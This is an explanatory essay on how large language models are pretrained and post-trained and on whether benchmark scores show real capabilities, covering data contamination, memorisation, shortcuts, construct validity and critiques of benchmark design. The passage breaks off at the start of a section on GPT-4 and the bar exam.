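# Evaluating what large language models learn from scraped data and human feedback

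## How the models are trained and what their builders claim

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and it writes answers, essays and software by choosing one piece after another. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers fit the model to trillions of words, mostly from the public web, and often to captioned images as well. In post-training, which covers everything later, they train it on example answers, on people's judgements of which answers are better, and on tasks that a computer can mark. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic then release their models with test scores and claims that the models can reason, program or do expert work.

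Those claims are about capabilities, which are dispositions to succeed on a whole class of tasks, including ones nobody has tried yet. A score records success only on the tasks in a test. How well it indicates the capability depends heavily on what the training data contained and what the training rewarded.

### Predicting the next token

Text enters a model as tokens, short strings of characters that each have a number and need not mean anything on their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokeniser that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and passes on the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.

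Pretraining is mostly self-supervised, which means that the data supply their own targets. Nobody has to label a web page, because at every point in it the right answer is simply the token that comes next. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, T for the number of tokens in the text, and p for the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the amount added grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

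Suppose a web page contains the line "7 × 8 = 56" and "56" is a single token. After processing "7 × 8 =", a half-trained model assigns 40% to "54", 25% to "56", 15% to "64" and 20% to everything else. Its loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39, the same as if it had chosen at random among four equally likely tokens. The model computes these percentages from a raw score for each token, and the training program uses calculus to work out how to change the scores. The score of the token that really came next should rise by 1 minus its probability, and every other token's score should fall by that token's own probability. One full step, treating "everything else" as one token, raises "56" to 49%, lowers "54" to 25% and cuts the loss to 0.72. Real training instead changes the billions of weights that produce the scores, in far smaller steps, averaged over many tokens at a time.

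Nothing in the formula refers to arithmetic. The loss falls when "56" becomes more probable, whatever change in the weights made it so.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can already do many tasks if the user phrases them as text to continue. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives translation as an example. The user types an English sentence followed by "translated to French is", and the most likely continuation is the French translation.

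### Adding images

Developers have two main ways of connecting pictures with language. One is contrastive training, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI made popular in 2021 with a model called CLIP and 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, u, and another turns each caption into a list of the same length, v. For a batch of N pairs, the training program measures the similarity s of every image to every caption and applies a cross-entropy loss in which the "next token" is the right caption:

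$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{e^{s(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(u_i,v_j)/\tau}}$$

The constant τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. A corresponding term measures how well each caption can be used to identify its image, and the program averages the two terms. Training only requires the right caption to score higher than the others in the batch, so if most photographs of cows show grass, the model can often pick the right caption by detecting the grass.

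The other way is ordinary text prediction with a picture in the input. The developers cut the image into patches, turn each patch into a vector of the kind the language model uses for tokens, and place these vectors before the text. The model then predicts the caption, or the answer to a question about the picture, token by token, and the loss counts only the text. Here too the model can do well by a shortcut, such as predicting "yellow" after "The banana is" without using the photograph.

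### From web pages to a training corpus

The leading companies do not publish their pretraining text, so the best accounts of how web pages become training data come from open projects. Penedo and colleagues, at the company Hugging Face, documented each step in making their corpus, FineWeb. They started with the 96 snapshots then available from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of websites since 2007. They extracted the main text from the raw pages, leaving out most menus and boilerplate. They then dropped sites on a blocklist of adult content, kept pages that a language classifier scored at 0.65 or more for English, and removed pages with heavy repetition or other signs of poor quality. About 36 trillion tokens remained. Only about 40% of the documents pass the language filter, according to *FineWeb2* (2025), a sequel for other languages.

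Penedo and colleagues then used a method called MinHash to find duplicates, which are common on the web because of mirror sites, aggregators and pages built from one template. MinHash breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences, computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them in 14 groups of 8, and counts two documents as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints in any group match. If two documents share a fraction s of their distinct sequences, their chance of being counted as duplicates is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77% at s = 0.75 and about 5% at s = 0.5. The method is therefore good at catching near copies of whole pages, but nearly useless for finding a test question quoted in the middle of a long page about something else.

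The FineWeb team first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, expecting this to give the best data. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens, but small models trained on the result scored hardly better than models trained on text with all its duplicates. For one snapshot from 2013, a model trained on the text the procedure had discarded performed better than one trained on the text it had kept. The team then removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens. Further filters for missing punctuation, repeated lines and very short lines reduced FineWeb to 15 trillion. Because duplicates across snapshots remain, a page that stayed online for years can occur in FineWeb many times, and this repetition makes a model more likely to store its text.

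Benchmarks also influence the choice of training data. Penedo and colleagues judged each filter by training models with and without it and comparing their scores on eight standard tests. They also had a language model, Llama 3, grade 460,000 pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the grades, and used it to extract 1.3 trillion tokens of educational text. Models trained on this text scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects where guessing earns 25%, and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Models of the same size, trained on an equal amount of text without this selection, scored 33% and 46%. The selection tilts the corpus towards text that helps with such tests, although it adds no test questions, and people can reasonably disagree about whether this is teaching the subject or teaching the exam.

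Later open projects also draw on Common Crawl, so their datasets overlap. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on small models for personal devices, found that 11.6% of the tokens in its pool of public corpora were duplicates, mostly between collections derived from Common Crawl. The developers used benchmark results to choose their data, so they also removed benchmark questions, which would have biased the choice. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, reports that deleting every page that shared short word sequences with a test removed too much good text, so the developers made a list of sequences to ignore.

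### What the leading developers disclose

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official form (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Enforcement began a year later, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the rule took effect. On the form, providers list the kinds and rough amounts of data, their sources, and the websites their own software crawled, but they do not have to provide the data itself.

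OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports the highest range on the form for every medium: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The audio and video reached the model partly as transcripts and captions. The text figure is only a minimum, which FineWeb alone would meet. OpenAI names Common Crawl and its own crawler, GPTBot, as sources, and gives a collection period from about March 2013 to May 2026. It also lists ChatGPT conversations, text generated by earlier GPT models, and tasks that experienced professionals created to resemble real office work. OpenAI lists types of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services, instead of the most relevant domain names, which the form calls for.

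Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the training data even more briefly. In a single paragraph, it lists a "proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets, and text from other models, after deduplication and filtering.

Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which has been grading these summaries. In August, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl without saying which version, so nobody can look up which pages a model was trained on. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that lacked one. GPT-6 Astra's summary had a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Fable 5.1's had a C and a D+. The summary for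 Apertus, an open Swiss model, had an A and an A+, so the form allows good answers.

### Post-training

A base model given a question may well continue with more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. Post-training trains it to answer instead. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI established the classic post-training sequence in 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

First, people, or now often a stronger model, write good responses to a set of prompts. The developers then train on these examples with the same cross-entropy loss as before, usually computed only on the response tokens.

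Writing good answers is slow, and judging them is quicker. So the developers next have the model produce several answers to one prompt and ask people which they prefer. Anthropic, for one, engages crowd workers through outside platforms to make such choices. From the pairs the developers train a reward model, a copy of the language model with a new final layer that gives out a single number, r(x, y), for answer y to prompt x. If y_w is the answer that people preferred and y_l the one they rejected, the loss for the pair is

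$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\ln \sigma\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ converts the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer. If the rewards are 1.2 and 0.4, that probability is 69% and the loss is 0.37. If the reward model had swapped the two scores, the loss would have been 1.17.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses these rewards. The model, written π, answers a stream of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. What it maximises is

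$$\mathbb{E}\left(r(x,y)\right) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

where E is the average over prompts and the model's own answers, and π_ref is the model as it stood before this stage. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler or KL penalty, charges the model for drifting. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start costs 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.3 points of reward. Developers need some such brake because the reward model has only ever seen answers from models close to the starting one. Far from there its scores mean little, and unchecked training tends to find strange text that scores well and that nobody would want to read.

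The formula has an exact solution. The best π multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In theory, RLHF therefore only reweights answers that the starting model could already give, and an answer with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards. The effect on test scores has to be measured.

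Rafailov and colleagues used that solution in 2023 to do without the reward model. If the best π follows from the reward, one can also work backwards and express the reward through π: it equals β ln(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt that extra term cancels. Putting the rest into the pairwise loss gives direct preference optimisation (DPO):

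$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

When training begins, π equals π_ref and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63 once training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. The developers need only the pairs of answers and two copies of the model.

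With either method the target is human approval. A rater who cannot check a proof can only reward one that looks right.

Newer training gets around this for tasks that a program can mark. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a mathematics problem or writes code, and the reward depends on whether the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained a model from the Allen Institute for AI on example answers, then with DPO, then with verifiable rewards, and published the data for every stage. They also deliberately added instructions and worked reasoning to a late pretraining phase of 100 billion tokens, so even a base model can have had considerable practice at answering questions.

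The tasks for this kind of training are much like benchmark items, each with a question, a fixed answer and automatic marking. Ettinger and colleagues warn that most open research on verifiable rewards starts from models with undisclosed pretraining data, and that where those data contained the test, rewards unrelated to the right answer have raised scores as much as rewards for correct answers did.

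### Benchmarks and claims

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. When developers release a model, they rely on benchmarks for nearly every general claim they make about it.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, calls the model the most intelligent in the world. It reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 99% on ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them.

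Anthropic wrote in November that its newest model "sets a new bar in coding and the sciences". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, up from 32.4% for the version released ten weeks earlier. It also reports 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, up from 65.6%.

In October, the Chinese company Moonshot AI said that K3.1 Pro, part of its Kimi line of models, matched or nearly matched the strongest closed models. K3.1 Pro is the earlier K3 with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of domains. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on practical jobs done by typing commands into a computer, against 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

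Such scores depend on the test conditions. Anthropic's figure for Humanity's Last Exam is for a model with tools, and most scores in its table come from the highest effort setting available for each model. According to a footnote, each company's scores in one cybersecurity row rest on different tasks, so that row is a poor comparison. Whether Humanity's Last Exam measures "multidisciplinary reasoning," as it is labeled, is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures.

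### Three ways to get an answer right

Take the multiplication again, and suppose that the finished model completes "7 × 8 =" with "56".

The model may have stored the line, which appears on many web pages. If so, it would answer correctly by reproducing a string of characters, without doing any arithmetic. Success that depends on having stored the particular item or a near copy is called memorisation.

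A model may instead use a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the test without the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, it might have learned that "56" tends to follow a 7 and an 8 that appear near each other. It would then get 7 × 8 right and 7 + 8 wrong, but a test with only multiplication questions would not reveal this. Multiple-choice exams can also have shortcuts, such as when the longest option is right more often than chance.

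The model may instead use a general procedure that also gives 640,466 for 743 × 862, a product that few web pages are likely to contain. Generalisation is success on items that differ from the training data in ways that matter to the task. The claims in release documents imply that models generalise in this sense.

Models commonly combine memorised facts with procedures, as people do. Anyone who does long multiplication on paper recalls memorised single-digit products at every step, so finding that a model has memorised something does not show that it has no procedure.

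The three look identical when judged by a single right answer. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what was in the training data, which is hard to get even when the data are public because there is so much text. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 85,000 years to read FineWeb. Computers can search it for exact wording far faster, but such a search misses paraphrases, translations and the same problem with new names. Training on text from other models makes test questions even harder to trace. If GPT-5.6 had stored a test question, a reworded version could have reached GPT-6 Astra in the training material that GPT-5.6 generated for it.

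Outsiders cannot run even an exact search on training data that a developer keeps secret. Keller and Eisenmann describe a case from psychology in which GPT-4 matched or beat people on a collection of published tests of "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what others believe. Critics objected that the tests had probably been in the training data, but outsiders could not check because OpenAI had not released it. Anyone can search the training text of Olmo 3 for a test question, but only OpenAI can do so for GPT-6 Astra.

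## What a test score can imply in principle

Suppose a model answers 400 of the 500 questions in a mathematics benchmark correctly. Its score of 80% describes its performance on those questions, with the particular prompt and marking program used. Anyone who concludes that the model can reason mathematically, and that a school could therefore use it as a tutor, has made three inferences: from the 500 questions to all questions of the same kind, from success on such questions to an ability, and from that ability to good performance as a tutor.

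Inferring reasoning ability from a test score and inferring tutoring ability from reasoning ability each require their own evidence. A model could solve every school word problem by a method that few people would call reasoning, and a model that reasons well could still be a poor tutor.

### From 500 questions to all such questions

Pollsters infer from a thousand voters to a whole electorate, and the same formula works here. If the questions are independent random draws from a large pool, the 95% margin of error for a score p on n questions is

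$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points either way. The model's accuracy on the whole pool probably lies between 76.5% and 83.5%. Independence matters a lot. If the 500 questions came in 100 groups of five, and the model tended to get all five right or all five wrong, the test would hold little more information than 100 questions and the margin would approach 7.8 points.

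The formula also assumes that the model has no special history with these questions. Let f be the share of the questions that it saw in training, and suppose it gets 95% of those right. If s is the overall score, its accuracy on the unseen questions is

$$a_{\text{unseen}} = \frac{s - 0.95f}{1-f}$$

With s at 80%, this gives 80% if f is 0, about 74% if f is 0.3, and 57.5% if f is 0.6. In the last case, the model correctly answers 285 of the 300 questions it has seen and 115 of the 200 it has not. A rival that scored 75% without having seen any of the questions would rank lower despite being much better at this kind of problem. Lengthening the test to 50,000 questions, with 60% of them still leaked, would shrink the margin of error to about a third of a percentage point but leave the score at the same misleading 80%.

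The 95% is a guess. If the model memorized the leaked questions less well and gets 85% of them right, its accuracy on the rest at f = 0.6 is 72.5%. The leaked questions may also have been easy ones that the model would mostly have solved anyway. In that case, its accuracy on unseen questions understates how well it would have done on the whole pool without the leak. Outsiders rarely know f, and auditors of real benchmarks have to estimate it indirectly.

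### From success to an ability

Psychologists met the same difficulty with tests of intelligence and personality. In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. Its main innovation was construct validity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two of the committee's members, explains the idea by contrasting it with older kinds of validity.

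A test has predictive validity if its scores correlate with a later outcome that somebody cares about. An employer may use a block test because it predicts good work, even with no interest in whether applicants can manipulate blocks. If the tester measures the outcome at the same time as the score, the term is concurrent validity. A test has content validity if its items are a systematic sample from a defined universe of items. Construct validity applies when no outcome or universe of items fully defines the quality being tested, such as anxiety or reasoning.

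Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. Further studies could help to decide. In the example, the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and with how badly people think under electric shock, but have almost no correlation with social class or career aims. If the test measured ambition, we would expect a different pattern. Cronbach and Meehl called such a web of expected relations a nomological network, and they held that a tester who keeps getting negative results cannot continue to claim that the test reflects the construct.

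Their discussion of coaching applies directly to training language models. A test remains a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, but it is a poor measure if coaching raises only the score. Checking whether models trained on FineWeb's selection of educational pages also improved at other kinds of schoolwork could settle whether they learned the subject or only the exam.

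Evidence that a test is valid for people may not apply to models. In a classic theory-of-mind test for children, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the child has to say what that person thinks is inside. Keller and Eisenmann report that in 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent and found that GPT-3.5, which passed the original test, often failed to account for the change. Other researchers found in 2025 that many errors of this kind disappeared once the text stated that a person can see into a transparent bag. The models had failed partly because they didn't make that inference themselves, so neither the original pass nor the later failure was a clean measure of how well they track beliefs.

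### The machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a system could pass every possible test of an ability and still lack it. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says, which refines Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by their conversation.

Block imagined a team that writes down every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is finite because a person can type only finitely many strings in an hour. A simple machine stores the list. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. After the interrogator's next remark, it keeps only the conversations that begin with those three lines,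 picks one and types its fourth line. It repeats this process for the hour, and its replies are sensible whatever the interrogator types. Yet Block wrote that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the team thought of every clever remark in advance.

Block discusses an estimate that the list would contain 10^1500 strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe, and replies that the machine only has to be logically possible to refute a claim about what intelligence is. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes the example by arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

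Block's argument has most force against short, fixed tests, and much less against fresh questions from a set too large to store. The answers to 500 four-option questions fit in 125 bytes, so a high score on a fixed public test doesn't rule out a lookup table. But a table of all the products of ten-digit numbers would need more than 10^20 bytes, while a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each holds only 2 × 10^12. A model that gets nearly all of a random sample of such products right, without a calculator, must be computing them.

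Ruling out pure lookup still leaves tricks that need less storage. Block also described a hybrid with a smaller store of conversations and a set of stock responses like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by reacting to keywords. Such a machine might do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and stops paying attention.

Block thought a mind could work differently from a human one. If Martians wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent because their psychology differed from ours. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) makes the same point about language models. A model that uses a general method of adding is competent at addition even if no human adds that way, but a model that looks up sums in a giant table is not. Studies of a model's internals can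 sometimes establish which it does.

### Competence and performance

The lookup machine performs well without having the ability, but a system can also have an ability and perform badly. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) urged researchers to make the same distinction for machines. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" by a slip of the tongue still knows the verb. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating without support than at a supported one, apparently surprised.

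Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers almost always use this distinction to discount language models' successes and rarely to excuse their failures. They describe several misleading failures. One team asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Models often did better when the team compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences, which tests grammar without requiring the model to talk about it. In another study, people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When a second researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

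A model's answer can also depend on its computing time. Huginn-0125, an experimental model, can run more or fewer internal steps before it answers. It was given a sentence to complete about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". With a few steps it preferred "jars", and with more it preferred "glow sticks".

A low score may reflect poor elicitation. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and extra training to bring out what a model can do. An advocate can explain away any failure by naming an obstacle, but testers can remove the obstacle and test again. Researchers who suspected that only the wrong vocal tract kept chimpanzees from speaking raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, and Firestone takes this as a reason to think that the limitation was real.

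It is harder to remove an obstacle from a test when people disagree about whether it is part of the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat people on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was reordered, and took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a programming tool. The failure is evidence against the models' ability to reason by analogy if that ability includes counting, but not otherwise, and researchers can't decide what "analogical reasoning" should include by collecting more test scores.

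### Whether text alone can teach meaning

Bender and Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however well it does on tests. They defined meaning as the relation between linguistic form, which is the observable marks and sounds of language, and what a speaker intends to communicate.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply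 convincingly with the sort of praise B used to send. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

The octopus story predicts that a system trained only on form will eventually fail. It also claims that such a system lacks understanding, which could be true even if it never failed. The prediction has done badly. In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", got poor continuations, and argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. In the same year, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, a base model, scored 100% on two-digit addition with examples in its prompt. The octopus also had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas language models are trained on web text, which includes advice on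 bears.

Defenders of the argument can answer that numerals are forms, so a model might manipulate them correctly without knowing what a number is. This protects the claim about understanding, but if correct answers never count as evidence of understanding, wrong answers are poor evidence against it.

Piantadosi and Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), rejected the definition instead. They held that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and that text carries a great deal of information about those relations. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, argues that use is what matters. A five-year-old uses language well but cannot draw a syntax tree, so a model's failure to draw one shows little about whether it can use language. In an informal experiment, Lupyan asked people and GPT-5 to write sentences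 that were grammatical but meaningless, such as "Burpy trees monkey in mountain poodle", and raters found the two sets about equally meaningless. This is good evidence that GPT-5 has a command of grammar, but it hardly bears on communicative intent. Lupyan also asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users can all be dupes. Even if ChatGPT understands nothing, they need not be, because a tool can be useful without understanding anything.

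The octopus argument applies strictly only to base models trained on text alone, so it describes current models poorly. Bender and Koller allowed that training data connecting language with something outside it could teach some meaning. Captioned photographs provide this connection to a degree, and so does a program that runs a model's code and reports whether it worked.

A claim that a model understands, unlike a claim that it solves some kind of problem, depends on this dispute, so anyone who makes it should say which sense of "understands" they mean.

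### Equal scores, different models

Two models with the same score may have learned different rules. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. These models can still behave differently on other kinds of data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies had almost identical accuracy on the standard test, but their accuracy on pixelated versions of the images varied many times more.

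McCoy, Min and Linzen found a starker case with language in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020). They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A copy can do well on the standard test by treating sentences that share the same words as having the same meaning. This shortcut fails completely when the subject and object are swapped, and how much each copy relied on it was a matter of chance.

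These were small models trained for one task. Frontier models are trained on far more varied data, which should eliminate many bad rules, but nobody is likely to train one 50 times to find out how many remain. The logic still applies to comparisons between frontier models. By Moonshot's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 score within a point of each other on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is weak evidence that they would do equally well at typing commands in an unfamiliar system.

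### How benchmark designers justify their tests

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how far existing benchmarks meet such conditions. They began with 46,114 papers, published up to 2024, from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and selected the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts read those papers, kept the 445 that presented a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

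| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it sets out to measure | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Chooses at least some items by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Scores at least partly by exact match with a set answer | 81.3% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Presents evidence that the test is valid | 53.4% |

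The margin-of-error formula for generalizing from a test's questions to all such questions assumes that the questions were drawn at random, and in most benchmarks they were not. In 12.3% of cases the designers took all their items from whatever data were easily available, and in another 27.0% they took some of them that way. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a score on them gives little evidence of performance on problems with awkward numbers.

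Definitions are a weak point too. The reviewers judged that 47.8% of the definitions designers offered were for contested concepts, such as "harmlessness", that have many possible definitions or no clear one. If two groups mean different things by "harmlessness", evidence that satisfies one may not convince the other. Cronbach and Meehl gave the same warning about "aggressiveness" in 1955.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define what they want to measure, measure only that, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused material, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and justify the test's validity. As an example, they apply the list to GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. Its designers wrote the questions from scratch, had people check them, and said they meant to probe "informal reasoning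 ability". But solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic. Bean and colleagues would have the designers estimate how much each skill contributes, and let models answer with a formula that a computer evaluates, so that arithmetic slips do not lower a score for reasoning. They would also hold some questions back from publication, reword others to check that scores survive, and sort the models' mistakes by type. They consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics questions, but see a problem when people interpret it as a measure of logical reasoning.

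The review has three limits. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review left out tests that companies released without peer review, which make up a good part of the tables in launch announcements. It also accepted weak evidence of validity, such as a suggestion in a paper that its test design better captured what users want.

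Benchmarks remain useful to engineers even though their validity is weak. An engineer comparing two versions of a model needs the better one to score higher most of the time, but does not need to know exactly what the score measures. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) introduces the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and studies why they have driven progress despite their faults.

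### Estimating abilities from many scores

A single benchmark may have confusing instructions or wrong answers in its key, but with many benchmarks, one can look for what the scores have in common. If two tests both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other, which psychologists call convergent validity. The two tests should also correlate more with each other than with a geography quiz, which is discriminant validity. Without the second condition, the scores might reflect only a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

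Model size complicates this, because larger models tend to do better at everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by one of the authors of the benchmark review, proposes a statistical model that separates size, ability and error:

$$x = Lf + e, \qquad f = w\log n + \varepsilon$$

Here x lists a language model's scores on a set of tests, adjusted for guessing and for the way scores flatten out near 0% and 100%. The list f contains the model's abilities, which nobody observes directly, and L describes how heavily each test depends on each ability. The term e is error specific to a single test, caused for example by an awkward answer format. The abilities depend on n, the number of weights in the language model, and ε is the part of an ability that size does not explain.

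Older methods don't account for both model size and error in individual tests. Factor analysis, from psychology, includes the error but leaves out size. "Observational scaling laws", from computer science, relate ability to size but leave out the error.

Kearns fitted the model to the scores of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. Conventional factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzle sets shared. Larger language models scored higher on it. An earlier team had found a similar factor in other data and called it "artificial general ability". In Kearns's model, two factors accounted for 41% and 36%, and a third for 14%. The third was strongest on puzzles that require keeping track of several steps, and it appeared mainly in the largest language models.

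Kearns concludes that the single general ability was a stand-in for size, but the thesis's own results make this doubtful. When the analysis used the adjusted scores but left out the size term, the three factors explained almost the same shares of the variation (41%, 37% and 14%), so the adjustment seems to have split the dominant factor. All three factors still rise with size.

The thesis also tests prediction by leaving out each puzzle set in turn, estimating abilities from the other 18, and using them to predict the best fifth of scores on the missing set. The average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for observational scaling laws, and the new model was more accurate on 12 of the 19 sets. This difference in error could easily be chance (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single set. The approach is promising, but there is not yet good evidence that it predicts better.

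Even a better version of the analysis would not remove every kind of error. Averaging over many tests cancels mistakes peculiar to each, such as a wrong answer key, but not mistakes the tests share. If several mathematics benchmarks leaked into the same web pages, models trained on those pages would do well on all the leaked benchmarks, and this would appear in the analysis as mathematical ability.

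### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, comfortably a pass. The percentile attracted more attention, but it depended on who the other test takers were.

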